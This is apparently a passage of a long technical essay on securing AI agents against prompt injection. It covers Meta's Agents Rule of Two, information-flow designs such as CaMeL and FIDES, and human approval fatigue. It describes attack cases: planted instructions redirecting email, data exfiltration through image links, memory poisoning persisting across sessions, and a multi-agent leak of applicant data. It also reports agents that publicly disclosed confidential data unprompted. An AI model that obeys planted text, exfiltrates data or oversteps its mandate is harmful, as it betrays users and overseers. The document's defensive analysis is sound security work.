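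The result comes from one simulated company and one task. Automated judging classified the runs, and people reviewed 29 of them, confirming a public disclosure in all 29 and agreeing with the automated classification in 26. The main finding therefore looks sound for the conditions tested. Cyberhaven has an obvious interest in the result because it had announced, on 5 November, a product for securing data used by agents (Cyberhaven, 2026). That was less than four weeks before the article appeared, though the experiment did not include the product.

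A model that better resists prompt injection would not necessarily help here, because there was no hostile text. Permission to read and permission to publish are separate, and the agents had both for the same material. The company could put the approved sales figures in one folder and give the publishing agent access to nothing else. If the report needed analysis of confidential records, a second agent with no way to publish could do it, and an employee could choose which results to pass to the publishing agent.

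## The Agents Rule of Two: limiting which powers an agent holds together

Cyberhaven's task would have allowed a company to give one agent the confidential records and another the power to publish. This split is an example of a broader approach, in which a company assumes that an agent will sometimes do the wrong thing and limits which powers it holds at the same time. Simon Willison described a version of this idea for data theft in June 2025, and Meta expanded it into a rule that October.

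### From the lethal trifecta to Meta's rule

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three capabilities that together let an outsider steal data through an agent:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any way for text or images under an attacker's control to reach the model
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry data out

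Each is an ordinary feature, and a single tool can supply all of them. Willison's example is a GitHub connector that could read public issues, open private repositories, and create pull requests (proposed code changes) that could leak private data. Vendors usually fixed such flaws by blocking the route through which data could leave. But users also combine tools from different makers, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting tools to agents, makes this easy. No single vendor can protect users from the risks of these combinations, so Willison advises them to avoid giving an agent all of these features together.

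The trifecta covers only data theft. A planted ticket that gets the hypothetical retailer's agent to pay a refund steals no data, and Zenity's early attack on Salesforce Einstein worked by changing contact records. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers these cases too. Until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably, Meta wants an agent to have no more than two of these properties within a session:

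- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something that lasts, such as a record, a file or an account balance. Meta says an agent that needs all three properties in one session should not run autonomously. It needs a person to approve its actions or "another reliable means of validation".

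The Agents Rule of Two takes its name from a similar policy for Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the addition of state changes because it covers the other harms an agent's tools can cause.

The retailer's agent has all three properties because it reads tickets, opens customer records and pays refunds. A check by ordinary code of each refund against the payment record would probably count as reliable validation under Meta's rule. That check would not cover the agent's written replies, which could still contain another customer's address.

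### Email-Bot in its three permitted forms

Meta's main example is Email-Bot, a hypothetical assistant that summarises new mail, searches the inbox and sends replies. A spam message could contain instructions to collect private emails and forward them to an attacker. Removing any one property prevents this attack, but each removal has a drawback for the user.

| Form | Meta's restriction | What the user gives up |
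|---|---|---|
| [BC], no untrustworthy inputs | Email-Bot reads mail only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends | Help with mail from strangers, including new customers |
| [AC], no sensitive access | Email-Bot has no sensitive data, for instance because it runs in a test environment | Any use of the real inbox |
| [AB], limited communication | Email-Bot writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft | Unattended replies to strangers |

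Accepting messages only from trusted senders doesn't keep out all untrusted content. Evoke Security (2025), a security company, objects that attackers often take over genuine accounts and write to the owner's contacts. A friend may also innocently forward a stranger's message. In another example, about an internal coding agent, Meta proposes filtering data by author rather than sender. This would handle forwarded text better, but it requires a record of authorship, which text pasted into a Salesforce note doesn't have.

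Email-Bot can do little of an email assistant's job without access to real mail. The [AC] form suits Meta's web research assistant much better, which visits arbitrary sites and fills in forms. Its browser has no saved logins, and it has little private information beyond the user's request.

The [AB] form keeps Email-Bot the most useful, but its two versions, a list of trusted recipients and human review of drafts, aren't equally strong. The list would stop Email-Bot from sending the inbox to a stranger. It probably wouldn't stop another attack Meta lists, phishing messages to the user's friends, because friends are likely to be trusted recipients. A person who read the drafts might stop both attacks.

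Restricting email is also not enough if data can leave another way. During EchoLeak, Copilot couldn't send email, but the data left in the address of an image. Meta's travel assistant, another [AB] example, may visit only addresses that trusted sources have returned, not ones it has composed itself, which would keep it from writing private data into an address.

### Why the session matters

A new session begins with an empty context window, so text the agent read in an earlier session can't influence it unless something brings that text back. A company can therefore divide a job between sessions. An AI travel agent could compare hotel websites in one session without seeing any private data. The user could then type the name of the chosen hotel into a new session, where the agent has access to the user's calendar and payment card but never sees the websites.

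Meta also describes how an agent can change powers within a session. The agent starts in [AC], browsing the internet without access to anything sensitive. When it needs internal systems, it gains [B], and the software disables its external communication. The web pages are still in the context window, so the agent is now in [AB]. The switch has to be one-way because, if communication were restored, text in those pages could cause the agent to send out private data.

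Meta mentions only disabling communication, although [C] also includes changing state. An agent that could still edit the customer database might follow a web page's instructions to corrupt it, without sending anything out. The internal access would therefore also have to be read-only. Meta omits the details for brevity and tells developers to focus on breaking the path from [A] through [B] to [C].

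An empty context window offers less protection if the agent keeps notes. Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Memory*, tested two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, that store instructions and preferences in files for later sessions. Outside content rarely made the agents rewrite those files. But when the researchers put hostile instructions in the files, those instructions could influence both the current session and later ones. How often this happened varied widely with the model and the attacker's goal.

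In *MemHarmBench*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) exposed agents to planted instructions, checked whether the agents had saved them, then removed the source and began a new session with a legitimate task. When an agent had saved an instruction planted in outside content, the instruction changed its later decision in 59 to 76 percent of cases, depending on the agent and model. Deleting the original document is therefore not enough. The agent usually finished the task in an orderly way, so the user would have had little reason to look for a problem. These rates don't measure how easily a stranger can get an instruction into an agent's memory, because the initial task explicitly asked the agent to adopt a working convention.

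Meta's post doesn't mention memory. A commentary also titled *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) asks whether changing state includes the agent's internal state, and guesses that Meta meant only outside actions. It would be safer to count internal state too. Saving a note would then count as [C], and a later session that loaded a note based on a stranger's text would have [A] from the start. The retailer's agent, for example, would have [A] whenever it opened last week's summary of a customer's message. McKerchar, in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, a guide for the security company Sophos, recommends logging memory writes as security events, which would at least help staff find the note afterwards.

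### Harm from only two properties

Meta's original diagram labelled the overlap between [A] and [C] "safe". Willison objected that an agent which reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm even without access to private data or systems. He added that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that [B] covers any sensitive system, not only private ones. An agent without [B] may change things freely only where no change could seriously harm its user, such as in a tightly restricted sandbox. Meta also relabeled all the overlaps from "safe" to "lower risk".

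The reply answers the objection largely by definition, since any system where an agent could do serious damage counts as sensitive. The company still has to recognise such systems. A reviewer who looked only at the account permissions of Cline's issue-sorting agent might have classed it as [AC]. But the agent could reach the publishing tokens through the shared cache, so in practice it also had [B].

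The other pairs leave risks too. Prompt injection can still make an agent in [AB] give its user a misleading summary. Meta acknowledges that its rule doesn't prevent such lower-consequence results. An agent in [BC] can do damage without any attacker. Cyberhaven's agents, which worked from internal documents and could publish, would broadly have fitted [BC], and they usually disclosed confidential information. Meta lists agent mistakes and excessive privileges among the problems that its rule doesn't solve.

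### When people approve everything

Human approval is Meta's main condition for letting an agent hold all three properties, so the agent's safety depends largely on how carefully people read the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 percent of permission prompts. This figure alone does not show that users approve carelessly, because most prompts are probably for safe commands.

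Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic has an interest in the result, because it used these figures to justify making its own automated alternative the default. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose and may have been less careful than usual. But the low stakes don't easily explain why they did worse as the session went on. If the retailer's agent proposed 60 refunds a day and one clerk had to approve them all, the clerk would see more than 50 prompts in a single day.

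Showing people fewer prompts doesn't necessarily help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group approved each action separately, while another set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

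People with standing rules saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but the share of overreach they blocked was 20 percentage points lower. Standing rules protect people only if they are willing to choose "never" in advance, and this group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, which sent most of the decisions back to them. Participants approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group.

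A prompt may also leave out what the person needs to know. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action itself. Suppose Email-Bot asks to send a price list to an address at a client company. The user can see the recipient and the attachment, but the right answer may depend on whether Email-Bot is acting on the user's own request or on a sentence in a stranger's email.

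*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but didn't explain how it would affect the files. Some reports involved both.

People may do better with fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections probably concern design rather than safety, but they show that users read plans. McKerchar recommends approving safe, frequent actions automatically and saving human attention for rare, irreversible ones. At the retailer, this could leave the clerk only a few unusual refunds to approve.

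Meta accepts that a user may blindly confirm a warning, and says that companies need several layers of defence. It also plans to research oversight agents, which would check another agent's actions in place of a person. Anthropic's auto mode already works somewhat like this, using a classifier to review each action. The classifier blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands in the experiment, far more than the testers did, but that is hard to call reliable in Meta's sense when an attacker can keep trying. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

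### Products that need all three properties

McKerchar argues that the danger comes from the features companies most want: reading their data, understanding outside material and taking action. Agentforce needs all three, since a sales agent has to read enquiries from strangers, look up customers and reply. McKerchar adds that pilot projects have failed because the agents were too constrained to be useful. Meta concedes that its rule is a bad fit for some sought-after uses, such as background work where stopping to ask a person would be disruptive or ineffective. For present uses, it prefers human approval and conventional software limits.

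Such products appear to be the norm. *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, 2026) scored 100 agents in ten classes and found the lethal trifecta in 98. The two exceptions were a general assistant and a data engineering agent.

The survey, known as AIRQ, counted features and did not test attacks. According to Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction*, an agent had the trifecta if, in its documented default configuration, it met three conditions:

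- It took in content written by anyone other than its operator.
- It could read private or privileged data.
- It had any default channel for sending data outside the operator's control.

An agent counted however good its defences were. An Email-Bot that needed a person's approval for every message would probably still have counted, although Meta permits that design. The 98 percent is therefore not the share of agents that break Meta's rule, and it doesn't support the claim by Neelou and colleagues that one hostile document can compromise nearly all of them. Neelou and colleagues also attribute the lower risk of some classes to those agents lacking part of the trifecta. This is hard to reconcile with their own count, in which only two agents lacked any part.

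The choice of agents probably raised the figure as well. Adversa AI excluded chat-only products and those without enough public security evidence, and it picked agents to cover each class rather than at random. A pipeline of AI models collected public documents, built the profiles and calculated the scores. People reviewed the results it flagged and approved the final list.

Adversa AI's *AIRQ* (2026), the survey's press release, calls the survey independent. But Adversa AI sells AI security and led the project, and all three named authors are affiliated with it, though contributors also came from other organisations. The basic finding is still plausible, because a business agent that reads no outside text, sees no private data or can send nothing out would be of limited use. The exact figure reflects Adversa AI's definitions more than the number of agents an outsider could control.

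A company that wants all three properties without constant approvals can divide the work between agents. At the retailer, one agent could read the ticket without access to customer records and pass on only an order number and a reason from a fixed list. Another could handle the refund without seeing the customer's message. This would work for a late parcel but not for a complaint that doesn't match any reason on the list. CaMeL and FIDES are designed to give finer control by tracking where each piece of data came from.

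### Identity, duration and revocation

Meta's three properties cover only part of what determines the damage an agent can do.

| Question | What the Rule of Two covers |
|---|---|
| Authoritative sources | Trustworthy authors in the [BC] form, but not which source should settle a fact |
| Untrusted inputs | Whether the agent can process any |
| Acting identity | Not covered |
| Access duration | Only how long text stays in the context window, not how long a credential works |
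| Revocation conditions | Only the loss of communication when an agent switches to [B] |

An agent either has [B] or doesn't, regardless of how much it can access. The retailer's token for one ticket and its 30-day token for all tickets therefore both give an agent [B], although the second puts far more at risk. Meta says its rule supplements least privilege, the principle of giving a program only the access it needs.

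The identity an agent acts under also affects what a company can find out after an attack. Neelou and colleagues report that coding, browser and workplace assistants generally act under the user's identity, so the logs record a hijacked agent's actions as the user's own. An agent with its own account leaves a clearer trail, but that account may have much wider access than any one user.

Ending a session can give a false sense of safety, because it clears the text that might have misled the agent but does not cancel the agent's credentials. Meta's rule would not have stopped the Drift thieves, who used stolen tokens without going through the agent.

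An agent's properties can also change after approval. If a company adds an email tool to an agent that had only [A] and [B], the agent then has all three. Meta suggests that tools could declare which properties they add, so that software could block an action or ask for approval when the combination became unsafe. This check would detect the new email tool, but the company would still need a separate way to withdraw access after a theft.

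## CaMeL and FIDES: tying each tool call to the origin of its data

To block a tool when an agent's powers become unsafe in combination, software must track what the agent has read. Meta's rule does this for a whole session. CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, and FIDES, from Microsoft, do it for each piece of data and check the record before each tool call. An agent can then read a stranger's email, open private files and send messages in one session, as long as each call follows rules about where its data came from.

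*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, and *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) introduced FIDES soon afterwards.

### Labels for who wrote the data and who may read it

CaMeL and FIDES both use information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s. The software attaches labels to each piece of data and passes them on to anything made from it. An integrity label records who could have written the data, and a confidentiality label records who may see it. The simplest labels mark data as trusted or untrusted and as public or secret, while more detailed ones list people.

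Suppose an agent writes a message using some meeting notes and a contract.

| | Meeting notes | Contract | Message based on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may read it | The user, Bob, Carol | The user, Bob, Dan | The user, Bob |
| Who could have written it | The user, Bob, Carol | The user, Dan | The user, Bob, Carol, Dan |

When a message draws on two documents, only people allowed to read both may read the message, so the software takes the intersection of the two lists of readers. Anyone who could have written either document may have influenced the message, so the software takes the union of the two lists of writers. If labels have only two values, one untrusted source makes the result untrusted, and one secret source makes it secret.

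Mixing data can therefore never make it more trusted or more public. This rule is deliberately cautious because nobody can reliably tell which parts of its input a language model used. If an agent reads 50 internal emails and one from a stranger, its answer counts as untrusted even if the agent ignored the stranger's email.

Combining labels in the same way can also catch mistakes when there is no attack. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to answer his email. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't authorised to see the figures, has asked about them. Only Alex may read a reply based on both emails, so the agent can't send it to Marco on its own. Labels of this kind would also have stayed attached to the figures that Cyberhaven's agents extracted from confidential files.

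### CaMeL: a plan made before anything is read

CaMeL builds on an idea from *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023). In that pattern, a privileged model has the tools and receives only the user's request, while a quarantined model without tools processes untrusted text. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's output by name, as in "display summary 1", without receiving its contents.

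This prevents planted text from choosing the agent's actions, but Debenedetti and colleagues found that the text can still change the data those actions use. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) goes through their example. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says the document's name and Bob's address are in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address. If somebody has planted text in the notes, the model may return a different address, and the assistant will follow the correct plan but send the document to a stranger.

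CaMeL closes this gap with an interpreter, a program that runs the plan one step at a time:

1. The privileged model turns the request into a short program in a restricted form of the Python language. The program finds the notes, extracts the name and address, fetches the document and sends it.
2. The interpreter runs the program and tags every value with its source and its permitted readers. The CaMeL paper calls these tags capabilities, though they describe data, while Hardy's capabilities carried permission to use a file.
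3. The quarantined model reads the notes and returns the name and address. The interpreter tags both as derived from the notes.
4. Before sending, the interpreter runs a policy. This is an ordinary function that examines the tool, its arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call.

In Willison's explanation, the policy for sending email requires a trusted recipient. CaMeL sends the document if the user's policies already list Bob's address as trusted. Otherwise, it can ask the user, who may notice an unfamiliar address. Instructions in the notes to delete files would have no effect, because the program contains no step that deletes anything.

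The file's name also came from the notes, so planted text could still make the assistant send Bob the wrong file. A second policy could require that the recipient have permission to read the file. Bob might then still get the wrong file, but only one he was already allowed to see.

### FIDES: a planner that decides one step at a time

Like an ordinary agent, the FIDES planner chooses each tool call after seeing the result of the previous one, so it doesn't need a complete plan at the start. FIDES keeps a label for the planner's context window. When a tool returns data that would make the context less trusted, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.

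Bob's request would go as follows if people outside the company could edit the notes:

1. The planner asks for the notes. FIDES labels the text untrusted and hides it in a variable.
2. The planner has a quarantined model extract the address and the document's name. FIDES puts each in a new variable, also labelled untrusted.
3. The planner fetches the document by passing on the variable that holds its name. The result combines the labels of the document and the name.
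4. The planner proposes to send the document, and FIDES compares the labels with the policy for the sending tool.

Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. One requires a trusted action, meaning that no untrusted text influenced the decision to call the tool or the arguments that matter. The decision to send passes because the planner never saw the notes. The address fails, so FIDES blocks the call. A version with human approval would ask the user instead.

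The other policy, permitted flow, requires that every recipient be allowed to read what the tool sends. If the notes and the document have the readers in the table above, FIDES allows the call with Bob's real address but blocks it with a stranger's. But if only the user is allowed to read the notes, FIDES blocks the call even for Bob, because the document's label includes the restriction on the notes that supplied its name.

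A company can require both policies or accept either one. The permitted-flow policy alone doesn't stop an injection, but it limits where the data can go.

Sometimes the planner needs information from a variable. It can open the variable, but the context then becomes untrusted and every later call that needs a trusted context fails. It can also query the quarantined model for a restricted answer. For a request such as "if any of these emails asks for a meeting, put it in my calendar", the planner first gets a yes or no. The quarantined model then puts the meeting details into a fixed format, and the planner passes them to the calendar without reading them. A stranger's email could influence whether the agent creates an event and what the event says, but couldn't make the agent do anything else.

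### Tasks completed and attacks stopped on AgentDojo

Researchers have tested both designs on *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security tests. The tasks cover office work, banking, travel and the messaging service Slack, and each security test combines a task with an attacker's goal. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), the attacker's text sits inside realistic content, such as the body of an email, and ordinary code then checks what the agent did, such as whether it transferred money.

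Costa and colleagues ran FIDES with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The table gives the share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

| Domain | Unprotected agent | Ordinary agent with policy checks | FIDES with policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Under attack, the unprotected agent carried out 152 of the attackers' goals, FIDES without policy checks carried out 21, and FIDES with policy checks carried out none. AgentDojo's scoring counted three successes against FIDES with policy checks, but Costa and colleagues rejected them after inspection. One reason they rejected such cases was that the policy had allowed the action, so zero means that no attack broke the rules they had set.

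With GPT-4o, average usefulness across the four domains falls from 84 percent to 50, which is more than the modest loss they describe. Their description fits stronger models better. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES's score on the travel tasks rose from 41 to 68 percent.

The labels were also unusually accurate, because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if an AgentDojo attack targeted it. A company has no list of the places where attackers will write.

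The CaMeL paper, as quoted by Willison, says CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo. Later tests by others support this for security but not for usefulness. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. SecureClaw is a rival design and its developers ran CaMeL through an adapter, so the gap may overstate CaMeL's weakness. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found that switching on CaMeL's policies halved the number of banking tasks it completed, so its completion rates are hard to interpret without knowing which policies were in force.

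CaMeL also requires more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, CaMeL needed 2.82 times as much input text and 2.73 times as much output text as an unprotected agent for the median task. Costa and colleagues did not measure the overhead of FIDES, but they note that each question to the quarantined model adds a step.

Some models now resist AgentDojo's attacks. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 attacks from a multi-agent version of the benchmark. With no defence in place, 36.1 percent of the attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 and none succeeded against GPT-5.5. They warn that stronger attacks could still work on GPT-5.5. A perfect score on this benchmark is therefore now weak evidence for any defence. The better argument for CaMeL and FIDES is that they enforce their rules even when an attack has misled the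 model.

### What the guarantees cover

Both designs assume that the user, the planning model and the tools can be trusted and that only the data may be malicious. They wouldn't stop an insider who asks a patching agent to clear the firewall logs, or an attacker who plants instructions in a tool's description.

CaMeL's main guarantee is control-flow integrity. The user's request and other trusted information determine the program, and nothing the agent reads afterwards can add a step to it. Untrusted data can still affect which existing branch runs. The policies provide a separate guarantee about the data that goes into each call.

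FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which means that secret data can't flow directly to where outsiders can see it. Outsiders may still learn something from what the agent does. If it books a courier only when a contract has been signed, the courier company can infer that the contract was signed without seeing it. Costa and colleagues accept this because a stricter guarantee would forbid almost every public action after the agent had read anything private.

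Neither design guarantees that an answer is correct, and an answer can also leak data. Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as harmless and check only tool calls. That setup would have missed EchoLeak, where the data left through an image in Copilot's reply. Microsoft now suggests treating links to unapproved sites as public channels, which would bring them under the policy. The same rule would have applied to each route researchers found for getting data out of Agentforce, if the company had labelled every one of them as a way out.

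Garby and colleagues argue that the guarantees of CaMeL and FIDES are weaker in practice than they look. They found that CaMeL can leak information through a branch the program doesn't take, and through repeated attempts that the tracking doesn't cover. They object to FIDES's deliberate exceptions, such as letting yes-or-no answers through, because an auditor can't tell an intended exception from a leak. Their alternative is a small programming language for agents, with a computer-checked proof that its labels hold for every program written in it. An agent built in it completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policies, and attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. A proof about labels can't ensure that the policy forbids everything an attacker might want to do.

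On the five questions, the two designs deal mainly with what the agent reads.

| Question | What CaMeL and FIDES control |
|---|---|
| Authoritative sources | The user's request directs the agent; a policy can also require that a fact come from a particular source |
| Untrusted inputs | Labels follow each item and limit which calls it can affect |
| Acting identity | Not covered; labels record who may read data, not which account calls the tool |
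| Access duration | Not covered |
| Revocation conditions | FIDES withholds some calls after the context becomes untrusted, but the credentials keep working |

The guarantee for one agent also doesn't extend to a group of agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL without additional policies. One read a database of job applicants, one sent notifications, and a coordinator passed work between them. The coordinator put text from the database into its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The notification agent therefore followed an instruction planted in the database and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Li and colleagues describe the general danger of an attacker misleading an outer agent into directing a more privileged inner one.

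The fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent and never with multi-CaMeL. If a company splits a job between agents, as the retailer might, it has to keep instructions and data separate, or the split will protect it much less than it seems to.

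### Who writes the labels and policies

Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to write and maintain CaMeL's policies. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) measures the harm when parts are missing. In one configuration that combined labels with other controls, the harm score was 0.39 when the labels covered 60 percent of the data and 0.69 when they covered none. Other layers of defence reduced the harm from incomplete policies but couldn't make up for a missing rule.

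The same work describes the mistake of cutting back on human approvals because labels are in place. With a weaker policy monitor, letting more actions through without approval saved effort while the labels functioned, but when they failed, the rate of severe actions was 7.7 percent instead of 1.7 percent. A company that makes this change depends much more heavily on its labels.

In May 2026 Microsoft began to supply some of this work ready-made by adding FIDES, as an experimental feature, to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sorts public bug reports. FIDES labels the reports untrusted, and once the agent has read one, it can't write to the project's files unless a person approves. A similar rule on running commands would have blocked the first step of the route Khan described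 at Cline.

But if a developer forgets to label a tool, the framework treats the tool's output as trusted and public. Microsoft has asked developers whether it should reverse this default. It should, because a forgotten label would then cause an unnecessary block, which somebody would notice, instead of a security gap that goes unnoticed.

Labels can also come from the systems that hold the data. GitHub's connector for agents has an experimental setting that labels files and issues from public repositories as public and untrusted, and those from private repositories as private and trusted. This saves a lot of work, but a customer's bug report is labeled trusted if an employee pastes it into a private repository.

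*Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) describes a simpler version that keeps one label for the whole session and blocks outbound tools after the agent reads confidential data that must not be sent out. This resembles Meta's one-way switch, but the block depends on what the agent has read, not on which systems it can reach.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks CaMeL's whole program before any tool runs, which allows rules about the order of steps. For example, a security team may require approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL would detect the missing approval only when it reached the disconnection step, perhaps after a long investigation. CaMeLoT finds the faulty path at the start and returns it to the model, which can add the approval. It sometimes rejects safe programs because it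 simplifies loops to check them.

### False facts and tasks that depend on reading

Labels can enforce a company's choice of authoritative source. The retailer could write a policy that makes the refund tool accept a purchase date only from the payment system. The tool would then reject a false date from a customer, even if the agent's model had accepted it. But only the customer can report that a parcel arrived broken. That claim will correctly be labeled "untrusted", and the retailer will still have to decide whether to pay the refund.

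Free text raises the same difficulty. Costa and colleagues describe an agent that summarises emails and sends the summary to a coworker. One email could contain instructions that make the quarantined model return an empty summary, and FIDES would send it because the user asked for a summary to go to that person. Requiring the message itself to be trusted would prevent this, but the agent would then need approval to send a summary of outside mail.

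Some tasks also can't be planned before the agent has read something. If a user asks an agent to complete whatever is on today's to-do list, the list determines the actions. Costa and colleagues put 5 percent of AgentDojo's office tasks in this category, along with 10 percent of its travel tasks, about 43 percent of its Slack tasks and 44 percent of its banking tasks. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES blocks most of these by design, because a stranger could have written the file, so users have to pay even legitimate bills themselves.

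CaMeL can handle such a task only if its program already includes a branch for what the agent finds. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) shows that this works surprisingly often, even for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Vague requests remain a problem because the planner must prepare for far more possibilities. CaMeL reduces task completion less when the model is stronger. On AssetOpsBench, a test of industrial tasks for several agents, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL without policies lowered completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

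Another answer is to give up on open-ended tasks. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, recommends research that deliberately accepts agents that can't solve arbitrary tasks in return for security. This suits many business agents, which have one job. *L3M* (2026) describes an agent that sorts bug reports without reading them. A separate model with no access to anything else reads each report and answers one question with one of three preset words. A hostile report can therefore pass on at most about 1.6 bits (log₂ 3) of information per question. An agent that had to fix the bug would need much more information.

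### How often a person has to approve

If every blocked call prompts a question, users may soon approve without reading. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), most of them at Microsoft, reply in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that companies already make agents ask before consequential actions, so labels should reduce the number of questions. They also object to comparing FIDES, run without approvals, with an unprotected agent that can take any action.

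They tested this on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini and added their own design, Prudentia. It uses FIDES but tells the planner the policies, so that the planner can look for a way to finish the task without breaking them.

| Agent | Approvals needed over all completed tasks | Tasks completed without any approval |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential call | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels | 32.4 | 35.5% |
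| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

With a different model, o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals compared with 36.8 for FIDES, and completed slightly fewer tasks. On WASP, a test of agents that use websites, Prudentia needed no approvals and no attack succeeded, whereas attackers diverted an ordinary agent in 15 to 61 percent of cases. However, WASP is an easy test of this point because its ordinary tasks are only commenting on a post or voting for it, and neither requires the agent to act on what strangers have written.

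The reply is convincing for companies that would otherwise ask people to approve every action. It is less convincing for a company whose agent now runs without approvals, because that company would be adding approval requests. The security result also assumes that people reject the planted actions they are shown, which most of Anthropic's testers failed to do.

Prudentia asks the user fewer questions partly because it can ask them to endorse a piece of content, meaning to declare its text trusted, instead of approving each action. Suppose a harmless email from outside the company lists ten things to do. Prudentia can ask the user once to endorse the email and then do all ten, while an agent that asked about each action would interrupt the user ten times. But if somebody had planted an eleventh item in the list, endorsing the email would approve that too, whereas asking about each action would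 have shown the user that item separately.

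## Guidance from OpenAI and six cyber agencies on identity, expiry and revocation

CaMeL and FIDES control which data can influence a tool call, but they don't determine which account makes the call or when that account's access ends. Two of the main guidance documents of 2026 cover both. In May, the Australian Signals Directorate and five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. OpenAI published *Agent security in the enterprise* in August.

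They largely agree on how an agent's access should work, as their answers to the five questions show.

| Question | The six agencies | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative sources | Rank the agent's instructions clearly, and check critical outputs against several sources | Don't let untrusted content authorise a consequential action by itself |
| Untrusted inputs | Filter and validate them, and take their trustworthiness into account | Trace how they could lead to harm, then find the control that would limit it |
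| Acting identity | A separate identity for each agent, with its own keys | A separate identity for the agent, tied to the user and the task |
| Access duration | Credentials that expire when the job is done | Short-lived credentials for one task and one resource |
| Revocation conditions | The end of a subtask, or unexpected behaviour | The end of a task, a changed runtime, suspension or compromise |

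The agencies and OpenAI disagree mainly about which jobs an agent should have. The agencies would confine agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, while OpenAI sets out conditions for giving them more than that. Neither document reports tests of its recommendations, so the case for them is based on reasoning and past incidents.

### From a request to an expired credential

OpenAI recommends creating access for one task and ending it with that task. For the hypothetical retailer's support agent, this could work as follows:

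1. The ticketing system asks the agent to settle a ticket. An identity service issues a task token, which records who made the request, which running copy of the agent will do the work (its runtime) and what the task permits.
2. The harness exchanges the task token for narrower ones as it needs them. One lets it read the order behind the ticket for a few minutes, and another lets it request one refund on that order.
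3. Before paying, the payment system checks that the token covers this order, that the amount is within $50 and that the task is still open.
4. When the ticket closes, the tokens expire. Staff or software then review any lasting effects, such as the refund and the reply.

The requester here is the retailer's ticketing system, so nothing a customer types in the web form can add a permission to the token.

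The exchange in the second step limits the damage from a leak. If the token for reading the order ends up in a log file, whoever finds it can read only that order, and only for a few minutes. The task token can be used to obtain other tokens, so it is more important for the harness to protect it.

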